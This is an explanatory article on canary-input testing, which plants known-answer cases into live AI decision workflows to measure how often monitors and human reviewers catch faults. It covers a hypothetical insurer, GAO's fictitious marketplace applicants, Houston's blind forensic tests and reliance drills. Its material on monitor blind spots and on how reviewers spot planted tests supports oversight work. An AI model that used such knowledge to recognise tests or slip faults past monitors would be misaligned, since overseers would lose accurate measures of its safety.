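# Canary-Input Testing of AI Decision Workflows in Production

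## What canary-input testing is

Canary-input testing checks the safeguards around an AI system that helps make decisions about people, money or content. Testers make up a case whose right answer they know, put it into the live workflow among the real cases, and watch whether the automated checks and human reviewers handle it correctly. The made-up case is called a canary input, or canary. The name comes from coal mining. Miners took canaries underground because a small bird that breathes fast succumbs to gas sooner than a person does, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*.

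Canary-input testing addresses a gap in ordinary reporting, where an organisation can truthfully say that a person reviews every risky case without knowing whether the reviews catch anything. Hopkins, who has a background in operational risk and investigations, argues in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that the words "human review" establish only that somebody was involved. Hopkins would want evidence that reviewers can catch realistic failures under their working conditions.

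Routine quality figures may not provide that evidence. The Duolingo English Test is an online language exam in which human proctors check alerts from an AI cheating detector. Its researchers added fabricated alerts for copy-typing (transcribing a text instead of composing one) to old exam sessions that contained no cheating, then gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors consistently scored above 90% on their accuracy metrics, but they upheld half of the fabricated alerts, according to Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*. The test covered only one exam and one kind of alert, but its set-up resembles that of any workflow in which people check what an AI has flagged.

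Automated checks have the same problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated the approach or tool offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. Operators also can't count on errors to stand out in the data. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used synthetic bundles of financial audit documents, 20 of them clean and 100 with one planted type of error each. The bundles with errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones, which the researchers could establish only because they had planted the errors. The study tested an early-stage system in a testbed, so it shows that such masking can happen but not how common it is.

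### The workflow and its error rates

A decision workflow is the whole path of a case: intake, the AI's recommendation, an automated check, human review, the action that follows, and the records. The automated check, called the monitor, inspects the AI's inputs or outputs and raises an alert or sends the case to a person. The review gate is the step where a person must approve, change or reject a case before any action is taken.

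A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a week, and an AI recommends paying or refusing each one. A monitor sends 1,000 of them to ten reviewers, 100 to each, and software settles the other 9,000 automatically. About 1% of the reviewed claims have a faulty recommendation, which is about ten a week, or one per reviewer on average.

That 1% is the prevalence, the share of all cases at a given step that are faulty. When prevalence is this low, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a reviewer, because someone who approved every recommendation unread would be right 99 times out of 100. The insurer also cannot easily find the missed claims afterwards. Some lead to complaints, but customers who received money by mistake rarely complain. Comparing reviewers with one another is of limited help because they can all make the same mistake. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, an engineering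 post from the company Qure.ai, gives an example from audio transcription in which three people mishear the same muffled word, so they agree perfectly and are all wrong.

Testers know in advance whether each canary should pass. A monitor or reviewer should stop a faulty canary and let a sound one through. The catch rate is the share of faulty canaries that are stopped. Testers use sound canaries to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases that are wrongly stopped. They need both kinds because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

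Each rate applies to a particular step. Suppose that the 9,000 claims that skip review contain another 18 faulty recommendations. The monitor has then caught 10 out of 28, or about 36%. If the reviewers stop half of the ten that reach them, their own catch rate is 50%, but the workflow as a whole stops only 5 out of 28, or about 18%. Although 990 of the 1,000 claims that the monitor sends to review are sound, its false-alarm rate is only about 10%, because the insurer had 9,972 sound claims that week. The insurer doesn't know how many faulty recommendations skipped review or how many there were in total, but it can use canaries to estimate the rates without those numbers.

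The usefulness of a given catch rate also depends on how common faults are. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor FlowX.AI, points out that an automated judge with a 95% catch rate still passes one unsupported answer in twenty, and puts the result at thousands of unflagged errors a month for a production claims pipeline. A pipeline would have to produce tens of thousands of unsupported answers a month to reach that total. The imagined insurer has 28 faulty recommendations a week, so the same judge would miss about six a month there.

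### One canary's path

Suppose the insurer's testers write a claim for water damage under a policy that lapsed two weeks before the pipe burst. The right answer is to refuse it. The testers place the injection point, the step at which the canary enters the workflow, just after the AI, and attach a made-up recommendation to pay $3,200. They list the claim in the canary registry, a restricted record of every canary's right answer and current status. They also give it a canary flag, a mark visible to the payment and reporting systems but not to the monitor or the reviewer. The monitor then inspects the claim along with the week's real ones. If it raises no alert, the claim goes to automatic settlement, where the payment system reads the flag and withholds the money. The testers record a miss for the monitor but nothing for the reviewers, who never saw the claim. If the monitor does send the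 claim to review, it becomes one of the hundred claims a reviewer handles that week. The reviewer either notices the lapse date and rejects the payment, which is a catch, or approves it, which is a miss. In either case, no money is paid, no letter is sent, and the claim is left out of the weekly statistics.

These measures are called containment. They matter because the downstream systems are real. Google warns that artificial traffic on a billing system could cause the system to charge actual customers. For a sound canary, the testers might use the same file with the policy still in force. If the reviewer refused it, that would count as a false alarm.

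Following the canary past the reviewer's decision can also expose cases where the reviewer catches an error but the faulty version is used anyway. Hopkins describes a court case in which a Florida lawyer had an AI-generated draft that cited nonexistent legal authorities. The lawyer said he noticed them, removed them and produced a clean version, yet the court received the faulty one. The same failure would occur at the insurer if a reviewer rejected a claim but an older, approved copy of it went to the payment system. Testers who checked only the reviewer's decision would record a catch, so to find the fault they have to check the instruction that the payment system received.

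Discovery occurs when a reviewer or a model recognises that a case is a test, after which the result no longer reflects normal behaviour. A volume cap is a hard upper limit on the number of canaries that testers inject in a period. At 100 claims per reviewer per week, five canaries would take up a twentieth of a reviewer's time.

### What a test environment leaves out

The insurer could avoid most of these complications by giving the same claim to the same reviewers on a copy of the system, but the copy would differ from production, partly in technical ways. Test environments are not fully identical to production, as Google notes, and tests seldom cover every scenario. *Synthetic Monitoring* (2017), an entry on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, adds that a company that runs many small services and updates them often can hardly reproduce in advance the exact combination of versions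 that will later run together. A claims workflow also depends on live connections to policy records, document readers and payment systems, and a canary that passes through those connections tests them too.

A trial session also changes the conditions for the human reviewer, who has no backlog, doesn't have a hundred claims to finish by Friday, and knows that somebody is looking for mistakes. The proctors in the Duolingo experiment believed they were doing ordinary work, and they upheld half of the fabricated alerts. They would very likely have upheld fewer if they had known to expect them.

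Companies that build AI systems already accept part of this reasoning. Răduță and colleagues first run candidate fixes for an AI agent on a fixed set of cases with known outputs, but they acknowledge that this cannot show whether a fix will work on real inputs. Microsoft treats testing AI workloads before release as non-negotiable and recommends that teams also test in production, with a mix of real and synthetic data. Its guidance covers testing the software, but not the people who review the software's output.

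A canary case is still synthetic, even when it runs through the live workflow. Google has found that synthetic traffic exercises most of a system's code but reaches few of the states that organic use produces. Canaries have a similar weakness. A batch of lapsed-policy claims yields a catch rate for lapsed policies, and perhaps for other errors that a reviewer would find by checking a date, but it doesn't show whether the same reviewers would notice an inflated repair bill.

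### Practices with similar names

Software engineers mostly use "canary" to refer to a canary release, which *Canary Release* (2014) defines as rolling out a new version to a small subset of users before giving it to everyone. Răduță and colleagues describe a canary release for AI agents in which the new version takes perhaps ten percent of live traffic, the old one serves the rest, and the operator compares the two. The new version handles real cases whose right answers nobody knows in advance, and if it is worse, customers bear its errors. Canary-input testing uses fake cases instead, usually on the system already in service. An insurer could combine the two methods by injecting canaries into a new version while it handles its first ten percent of live traffic.

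Privacy researchers plant canaries in training data. These are synthetic records containing a known secret, which the researchers later try to extract from the trained model. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, used emails with a four-digit code attached. They studied the model's memory, not a decision workflow. They found that canaries that appeared only twice in training left a detectable trace when other canaries in the same run appeared more often, but none when every canary appeared twice. A reviewer's queue is very different from a training run, but the result suggests that measurements made with planted test cases can depend on which other canaries are present.

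A canary string is a unique string of characters that the makers of a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, put into their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. BIG-bench introduced the device in 2022. It works more like a canary flag than a canary, and such a mark protects data only if the system that receives the data acts on it. *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the BIG-bench string, which implies that it had been in their training data. Google had chosen to filter by other methods.

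In shadow running, a new system receives a copy of real traffic and nobody acts on its output. Google calls this traffic teeing, and Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes tools that compare the current version's responses with the next version's. Medical researchers call it "silent" evaluation, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as testing a model in its intended clinical setting without affecting patient care. One British evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid the AI's findings from radiologists and clinicians. The paper lists removing the risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, as an advantage of this design. Because reviewers do not act on the output, shadow running cannot measure how well they resist that tendency.

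Replay uses recorded cases instead of live ones. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), for example, a candidate model generates new answers to past conversations. Recorded cases are realistic, but they rarely have a verified correct answer, and this kind of replay doesn't test reviewers.

### Other names for the practice

Putting known cases into live work is older than AI, and it has no settled name. In software it is called synthetic monitoring, which according to *Synthetic Monitoring* "runs a subset of an application's automated tests against the live production system" at regular intervals and raises alerts when a test fails. In the entry's example, an online car marketplace with close to a hundred services runs a script every five minutes that impersonates a user, adds two cars to her list of favourites and checks that the counter reads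 two. For work that runs in batches, the entry suggests feeding in a synthetic transaction and checking the final state, such as a database entry. An insurance claim used in the same way would be very nearly a canary input. It would raise two problems that the marketplace test does not, because human reviewers and language models may realise that the claim is a test, and the "right answer" to it may be wrong.

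Fields that test people have dealt with those worries for longer, and they use other names for the practice. Forensic laboratories call it blind quality control when they pass mock evidence to their analysts as casework, as a laboratory in Houston does. Retailers send mystery shoppers, and airports show screeners X-ray images with fictional threats in them. Data-labelling companies hide items with known answers in their workers' queues, and *How Do You Grade the Graders?* lists three names for these items: test questions, benchmark tasks and honeypots. Auditors and software testers use the term seeded errors, and a proposal aimed at people who work with AI assistants uses the term reliance drills. A search for "canary" and "AI" mostly finds material on releases and training data. Much of the experience with testing human reviewers is described under these other names, and it comes from fields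 where the person tested often had no AI recommendation to rely on.

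## Choosing what to test and where to inject

A canary tests only the steps it passes through, so testers should decide what the test needs to answer before they write the case. As a rule, they inject the canary just before the first step they want to test and read the result just after the last one. If the insurer wants to know whether it would pay a claim on a lapsed policy, the test covers the whole workflow, and the canary should enter at intake, as a customer's claim does. To learn whether the monitor notices wrong recommendations, the testers would inject between the AI and the monitor. To learn whether reviewers notice the errors that the monitor sends them, they would inject at the review gate. A test of whether a rejection stops the payment should start with a claim that a reviewer has already rejected.

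If the testers had submitted the earlier lapsed-policy claim at intake, without the made-up recommendation to pay, the AI might have read the policy dates and recommended refusal. That would have shown the AI handling the claim correctly, but the monitor and the reviewer would have had no error to catch.

### Three forms of canary

A complete fictitious case enters the workflow at the same point as real cases. For example, testers invent a policyholder, a policy and a burst pipe, and file the claim through the same web form that real policyholders use. The claim tests the identity checks, the document reader, the AI, the monitor, the review gate and the connections between them, so it can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. Similarly, US regulators require clinical laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, according to *Handoff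 at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

Testers who use a fictitious case give up control over which error the reviewer will see and whether a reviewer will see the case at all. No real customer's claim is at stake, but if containment fails, the insurer may pay the invented person, write to them and pass their details to other companies.

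Testers can also add a synthetic fault to a real case, for example by changing only the repair bill total in a genuine claim. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real luggage. The rest of the case stays authentic, and the testers choose exactly which error the monitor or reviewer will face. If they add the fault after the AI has processed the case, the test reveals nothing about intake or the AI's own mistakes.

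This method works only if the underlying case is sound. If the original repair bill was inflated, a reviewer might reject the claim for that reason, and the testers would record a catch even though the reviewer never noticed the planted fault. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, sets out steps that also suit the insurer: establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference copy, and only then introduce one known change. If a claim contained two changes, the testers could not tell from a rejection which one the reviewer had spotted.

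Overlaying a fault on a real claim can harm the customer who filed it. If the altered version replaces the original, the customer may be paid late or not at all. The insurer can avoid most of that risk by altering a copy of a closed claim instead of altering an open one.

The narrowest test changes only the AI's recommendation, just before a person sees it. For instance, the AI recommends paying a valid claim, but the reviewer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse it. This tests whether the reviewer examines the claim or just follows the AI. It doesn't test the AI or the monitor, which have already run. The Duolingo experiment was close to this, since only the alerts were false.

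On an open claim, altering the recommendation is the riskiest of these methods. The testers may be replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and if containment fails, a real customer loses money. The testers can also be mistaken about the right answer. If the AI was wrong to recommend payment, changing "pay" to "refuse" corrects the error, and a reviewer who rightly accepts the refusal is recorded as having missed a fault. To prevent this, someone has to decide the claim independently beforehand, which is hard to do in a live queue. A copy of a closed claim is again the safer choice.

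Whichever form they use to test reviewers, the testers should make sure that a careful reviewer could find the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this in an experiment with language models as the overseers. It used 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews, in which each wrong recommendation broke exactly one of the user's criteria. The evidence on display always included the excerpt that revealed the problem, so missing information could not explain why an overseer missed the fault. For the insurer, the lapse date must appear on the reviewer's screen or in a file the reviewer can open. The exception is when the insurer suspects that its screens leave out what reviewers need. In that case, the testers should submit the claim at intake and let the system assemble the screen.

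### Finding the step that failed

Suppose the insurer has improved its safeguards, so that the monitor now catches 90% of faulty recommendations and the reviewers catch 80% of those that reach them. The testers file 100 fictitious claims at intake, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the AI wrongly recommends paying every one. The monitor sends 90 to review and lets ten through to automatic settlement. The reviewers reject 72 of the 90 and approve 18. The workflow as a whole has stopped 72% of the canaries:

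$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$$

An insurer that looks only at the final outcome cannot tell what to repair. A 72% catch rate could come from a monitor that flags 72% of the faults and reviewers who catch every flagged one, or from a monitor that flags every fault and reviewers who miss 28% of them. In the first case the insurer should work on the monitor's alerts, and in the second it should perhaps give each reviewer fewer claims.

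Recording each canary's path solves part of the problem, because it would show that the monitor missed ten canaries and the reviewers missed 18. But the number of canaries that reach the reviewers still depends on the steps before them. With a monitor that catches 90% of canaries, the testers would have to submit only about 22 at intake to put 20 before reviewers. With the monitor from the earlier example, which caught only 36%, they would need about 56. If the AI recommended payment on only one canary in four, they would need about 89 even with the better monitor.

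Intake canaries also make containment more important. Of the 22, the monitor would miss about two and the reviewers would approve about four, so about six fictitious claims would reach the payment system approved for payment.

Intake canaries are useless for testing human reviewers who see only a tiny fraction of cases. Pistillo and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. If the intermediate filtering were random, testers would need about 40,000 flagged canaries to get 20 in front of a person. The filtering isn't random, and a blatant fault should be more likely to reach a reviewer, but no sensible volume cap would allow anything close to 40,000 canaries.

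The remedy is staged injection, in which testers inject separate batches at different points. A batch at intake measures the whole workflow, a batch between the AI and the monitor measures the monitor, and if testers inject 20 canaries at the review gate, all 20 reach the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI companies should measure the whole workflow by seeding flaws across all the activity of AI agents and calculating the share that get past both the monitors and the people. Apollo Research has seeded failures into real agent transcripts to find out what monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

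Multiplying the results of staged injections can give the wrong overall catch rate. The 72% is correct because the 80% applies to the claims that the monitor sends on. A batch that testers write themselves and inject at the review gate may contain faults that the monitor would never have flagged. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard. The monitor flags every easy fault and 20% of the hard ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. Each step catches 60% on average, so multiplying the two rates gives 36%. The workflow actually stops 50%, because most of the faults that reach the reviewers are easy.

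Experimental evidence from face recognition indicates that reviewers' performance depends on the system whose output they check. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of which belonged to different people whom a commercial algorithm had wrongly matched. The volunteers were less likely to spot a false match when the algorithm used a stricter security setting. A stricter setting lets through fewer false matches, but those that remain tend to be hard for people too. Success also varied among the four algorithms, although their accuracy was comparable. The researchers picked the most difficult pairs at each setting, and the volunteers had no queue to clear, so the size of the effect would not carry over to an insurer.

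The mechanism probably carries over. When the insurer changes its monitor, the mix of faults that reviewers face also changes, so their old catch rate may no longer hold. Testers can match the canaries to that mix by first running each planned canary through a copy of the monitor, then injecting at the review gate only those it flags, together with the alerts it produced. An alert such as "check policy dates" makes the lapsed-policy claim much easier to catch, and reviewers should get the same help with a canary as with a real claim.

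### An intake test of a government programme

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tested the federal health insurance marketplace with complete fictitious cases. Americans buy private insurance there, many with a subsidy that the government pays directly to the insurance company. An automated system compares each applicant's details with government records and requests documents when they don't match. The marketplace resembles the insurer's workflow in having automated checks backed by people, but the evidence comes from public benefits, and GAO does not describe an AI that makes recommendations.

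For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators created 20 fictitious applicants. Four applied in October 2024 for coverage for the rest of that year, and all 20 sought coverage for 2025. Some applied through the public website and others through insurance brokers. The 2024 applicants gave Social Security numbers that the government had never issued and stated incomes that would qualify for a subsidy. The investigators acted as ordinary customers would, phoned when the system told them to, and sometimes submitted counterfeit documents made with publicly available materials.

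The marketplace approved all four applicants for 2024, with full subsidies totaling about $2,350 a month. For 2025 it initially approved 19 of the 20, and 18 still had coverage in September 2025, with subsidies of over $10,000 a month. The subsidies were real payments to insurance companies. GAO found the results generally consistent with its tests of the marketplace for 2014 through 2016.

Of the 2 GAO applications out of 20 that were stopped, the marketplace cancelled only one, after the applicant failed to document citizenship. GAO dropped the other because the broker stopped responding, so the result of 18 out of 20 does not mean that safeguards caught 10%. Testers therefore need to record whether each canary was stopped and, if so, why.

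GAO's step-by-step account of the 2024 cases is more useful than the totals. Both applicants who used the website failed the online identity check, as the investigators had expected, and then passed it with fictitious documents. For the two who applied through brokers, the automated check in the brokers' systems correctly flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified, but the brokers then phoned the marketplace's call centre and got the applications through anyway. The marketplace also told one applicant that it had verified their income from the documents they had sent, although GAO had sent none. Because the applications came late in the year, the deadlines for the requested documents fell after the coverage had ended. A test at a single step would probably have missed this fault, which came from the timing of two steps that may each have worked as designed.

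GAO warns that its results "cannot be generalized to the overall enrollment population". The investigators designed a handful of cases to test particular controls rather than drawing a random sample of fraudulent applications. Four approvals out of four show that these routes were open in late 2024. They don't show what share of fraudulent applications succeed, let alone how many of the marketplace's millions of customers are fake.

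The test also had no sound canaries, so it could not detect a marketplace that turned away honest applicants, an error that also harms people. The Trump administration later removed about 760,000 people from marketplace plans in an anti-fraud campaign, then added some of them back. Appleby (2026) reports in *After booting 760K off ACA health plans*, written for NPR, that not all of those removed were the "phantoms" the government had claimed.

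No final report on the covert tests appears to have followed. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), published in July, still describes the results as preliminary and the work as ongoing, but it explains more about the failure at the call centre. Since October 2024, a broker whose application lacks a verifiable Social Security number has had to hold a three-way call with the customer and the call centre. But the call centre confirms the customer's identity with details such as name, address and date of birth, which may be public. GAO recommended stronger controls, such as a one-time passcode, and the health department agreed.

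### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing people with altered AI recommendations. They define people as over-reliant on AI when they try to follow its advice on a problem they would solve more effectively alone. A reliance drill tests whether people follow a real AI system's output after it has been deliberately made worse. People pass if they recognise and reject the mistake. Hunter and colleagues think the closest existing practice is the phishing simulation, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails.

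Applying this definition requires more than a catch rate. A reviewer who misses an inflated repair bill may have trusted the AI too much, or may not know what repairs cost. To tell which, the insurer would have to measure how often its reviewers catch similar faults without seeing an AI recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, proposes using this unaided catch rate as the indicator of a reviewer's competence and tracking the catch rate on seeded faults over time to measure vigilance.

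Hunter and colleagues set out five steps:

1. Decide how to impair the AI. The mistake should not be too obvious, but it has to matter. Where nobody can say in advance how large an error is unacceptable, investigators can plant errors of varying severity.
2. Assess the risk, weighing realism against possible harm.
3. Run the drill.
4. Look for collateral harm. This includes any bad advice that somebody acted on, anxiety among staff, and users who have become too suspicious of the AI. Debriefing helps with the last of these.
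5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving on to training or a redesigned workflow if warnings fail.

Testers can insert the mistake by hand or instruct a language model to mislead the user. Hunter and colleagues demonstrate the second method with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which wrongly answered a question about heart sounds that it normally gets right. Instructing a model takes less work, but hand editing suits canaries better because testers have to know exactly what the fault is, and a model told to mislead may invent an error that is harmless or that nobody has checked.

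Their main example concerns doctors who use an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. In about one email in a thousand, the AI would insert a small piece of inaccurate medical information. The email system would block sending during the drill, so no patient would receive the faulty reply, and a doctor who tried to send it would learn of the mistake at once. Doctors could suspend the drills when a message needed an urgent answer. At that rate, a doctor who answered 50 emails a day would encounter a drill about once every 20 working days. This would demand little of the doctor, but it would take a very long time to learn anything about one doctor's catch rate.

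Hunter and colleagues would keep some drills out of live work. They advise more caution where decisions are rushed, open-ended or irreversible, or where there are few fail-safes, because investigators may not be able to stop the drill in time. They consider live drills too dangerous in nuclear command and control, and would run them only in a dedicated training environment. They say the same of their military example, in which operators use an AI to spot hostile activity. Long training sessions could restore some realism by requiring the operators to stay alert for hours, as they would on duty.

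Hunter and colleagues propose the reliance drill but report no results. They outline a trial with at least about 150 medical students, split into three groups: one without AI, one with AI assistance, and one with AI assistance plus one or two drills with feedback. The trial would measure whether the drills reduced over-reliance and whether they made people reject good advice. No such trial appears to have been published since. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a similar suggestion, that companies periodically inject errors into AI outputs and share the reviewers' results anonymously.

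*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists studies that deliberately introduced AI errors, including false advice in a maze and an invented answer from a simulated customer, and recorded whether people accepted them. These studies used research tasks rather than a reviewer's ordinary queue. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise finds that most experiments in the field use artificial checking tasks and few examine how people oversee AI at work.

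In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams, and people used it less when they saw more errors. One planted error in a thousand should have a far weaker effect, unless the debriefings make each one memorable. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewer was a language model. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true figure, it looked something up every time. If people behave similarly, drills would find the most misses where reviewers believe the AI is nearly always right. Planted defects can, however, overstate how well reviewers detect natural ones, according to *Counting the Bandages*.

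### Scenarios for the insurer

After matching scenarios to questions, the testers should ask what would happen in each one if the canary flag failed and the insurer treated the case as real. The insurer could probably recover a mistaken payment, but a fraud report is much harder to take back once other insurers have seen it. The last scenario in the table therefore belongs in a training copy of the system. The second water-damage claim and the unaltered copy are suitable as canaries in the live system.

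| Scenario | Injection point | Right answer | Worst outcome if containment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented customer with a forged identity document claims for a stolen laptop | Intake | Stop the claim at the identity check | The insurer pays a person who doesn't exist and shares the false record with other companies |
| Water damage under a policy that lapsed two weeks earlier, with a recommendation to pay $3,200 | Between the AI and the monitor | Refuse | The insurer pays $3,200 that it does not owe |
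| The same water damage with the policy in force and a correct recommendation to pay | Between the AI and the monitor | Pay | The insurer pays for a pipe that never burst |
| A copy of a closed claim, with the repair bill raised from $1,800 to $8,100 | Review gate, with the monitor's alert attached | Reject the $8,100 payment | A real repair firm receives $8,100 for a job the insurer has already paid for |
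| An unaltered copy of a valid closed claim, with a correct recommendation to pay | Review gate, with a typical false alert attached | Approve | A real customer receives a second payment and later a demand to return it |
| A copy of a valid closed claim, with the recommendation changed from "pay" to "refuse" | Just before the reviewer sees it | Overrule the AI and pay | A real customer receives a refusal letter and a demand to return the original payment |
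| An invented claim that a reviewer has rejected, with an older approved copy still on file | Between the review gate and the payment system | Withhold the money | The insurer pays a claim that its own reviewer refused |
| A copy of an honest customer's claim, with the recommendation changed to "report for fraud" | Just before the reviewer sees it, in a training copy only | Reject the report | Other insurers refuse to cover an innocent person |

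## Making canaries that look like real cases

Discovery tends to inflate the catch rate, because a reviewer who recognises a claim as a test will probably examine it more carefully than the other 99 that week. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 50% of faults when they suspect nothing, and every fault in a claim they know to be a test. If they recognise one canary in five, the measured catch rate is:

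$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.60$$

The insurer would believe that its reviewers stop 60% of the faulty recommendations they see, when on real claims they stop 50%.

A reviewer can treat canaries differently without being sure which claims are canaries. Suppose that 80% of canaries, but only 5% of real claims, come from customers with no earlier correspondence on file. In a week with 95 real claims and five canaries, about four canaries and five real claims will have no earlier correspondence. A reviewer who suspects all nine will be wrong about most of them but will still give four of the five canaries extra attention. Some reviewers may also reject a claim because it looks made up, and that rejection isn't evidence of how they handle ordinary claims.

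*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study that gave laboratories some samples openly marked as tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories had higher rates of both false negatives and false positives on the disguised samples.

### The blind programme in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines evidence for the city, mostly for its police department. In September 2015 it began to slip mock cases into its analysts' casework, starting with blood-alcohol tests. Its Quality Division runs the programme. The division is separate from the laboratory sections and reports to executive management, so the people who prepare a case usually have no part in analysing it. The exception is firearms, where the section's own managers make the mock evidence.

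Before starting in each section, the division studied real submissions to learn which items, packaging, offences and wording were typical. Staff fabricate a file for each mock case. They generate the case number in the police department's records system, close to the supposed date of the offence. They take the name and date of birth from a website that generates fake identities, and the address from an online map of Houston. A drink-driving case also needs a made-up driving licence number in the Texas format.

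The evidence takes more work to prepare. For toxicology, staff buy tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration, peel off the vendor's label and pack the tubes in the kit the police use. For digital forensics, they either buy a phone and use it normally for a while to build up messages and searches, or buy a second-hand phone and have managers establish what it contains. For fingerprints, staff volunteers handle drink cans and tools. Their prints are on file under aliases, in the local database only.

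The case then goes through the police property room as usual. Analysts can see who requested the work, so the request has to carry a real officer's name. At first the division asked an officer by email to submit a request. In 2017 the laboratory adopted a records system that hides a case's test status from everyone outside the division, and several officers let the division file requests in their names. The division tells the officer about each request, because an analyst might phone with a question, and an officer who didn't know about the case would reveal that it was a test.

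By 2018 the laboratory aimed for mock cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework, calculated from the previous year's average. That came to 30 cases a month for seized drugs, 14 for toxicology and only one for firearms. The laboratory considered this manageable and expected it to eventually yield enough cases to calculate error rates.

By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 cases. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. That is 5.7% of the completed cases, or 5.9% of the 861 that remain after excluding 40 firearms "blind verifications", in which a second examiner knowingly repeats an examination without seeing the first examiner's conclusions.

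| Section | Mock cases completed | Recognised as tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Seized drugs accounted for most of the discoveries. At first the division had to use pure drug standards from a vendor, which didn't resemble drugs sold on the streets of Houston. It later persuaded the police to hand over drugs they were about to destroy.

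Many of the other clues had little to do with the evidence. Toxicology analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the division's staff began to write messily or with the wrong hand. Analysts also noticed several kits with consecutive case numbers arriving together. Two drug analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample and saw that their results were almost identical, so supervisors now give similar test cases to analysts who don't sit side by side. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection, and another analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would hold it. Fingerprint comparison staff discovered only one test case, because the chain of custody (the record of everyone who has held an item) listed the Quality Division.

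An analyst who correctly identifies a test gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test pays $1. Either way, the analyst has to give reasons, which the division uses to improve later test cases. The laboratory introduced the reward so that analysts would report the tests they spotted, but Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that it made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Analysts who check every case for signs of fakery don't work quite as they normally would.

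The reward also makes the 5.9% harder to interpret. One firearms examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", but she had never examined that gun. Hundl and colleagues don't say how many real cases analysts wrongly reported as tests, so some of the 51 discoveries may have been lucky guesses. Some analysts may also have recognised a test and said nothing, even with a gift card on offer.

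Sending the cases along the full route exposed a fault that an ordinary proficiency test would have missed. The form for one drug submission had a ticked box requesting fingerprint processing as well. Both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked it, and the laboratory has since added a third check.

Supplies for the programme cost about $30,000 in 2018, slightly more than the roughly $28,000 the laboratory spent on openly declared tests from outside suppliers. Toxicology accounted for nearly $29,000, mostly for blood tubes, and every other section needed less than $400. Five people in the Quality Division work on the programme, although one of them does most of the work. Hundl and colleagues conclude that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. They don't report salaries, which would presumably exceed the cost of supplies. The staffing estimate is more useful to an insurer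 than the supply figures, because an insurer doesn't need to buy blood tubes, though inventing a claim should take less time than preparing physical evidence such as a crowbar.

### Faults that look out of place

The Houston division builds whole cases, whereas airports add a synthetic threat to an X-ray image of a real passenger's belongings, which can leave a visible join. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) sampled 600 of these composite images from 14 machines at a European airport and asked 51 professional screeners to rate them, with at least 12 screeners per image.

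The screeners looked for two kinds of flaw, artefacts and unrealistic scenarios. An artefact is a visible trace of the projection, such as a weapon that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a bomb that floats at an angle above a laptop lying flat. An unrealistic scenario shows something no attacker would do, even if the image is technically perfect. The screeners' usual example was a threat in plain view, like a gun on top of a small purse. They found artefacts in 24% of the images and unrealistic scenarios in 26%, and 34% had at least one.

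Nearly all the flawed images showed trays. Screeners found a flaw in 65% of the images where the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, such as a jacket, a wallet and keys, but in only 8% of those where it projected one into a bag. Objects in a packed bag already overlap, and it is often impossible to tell which lies on top, so a threat looks natural in many places.

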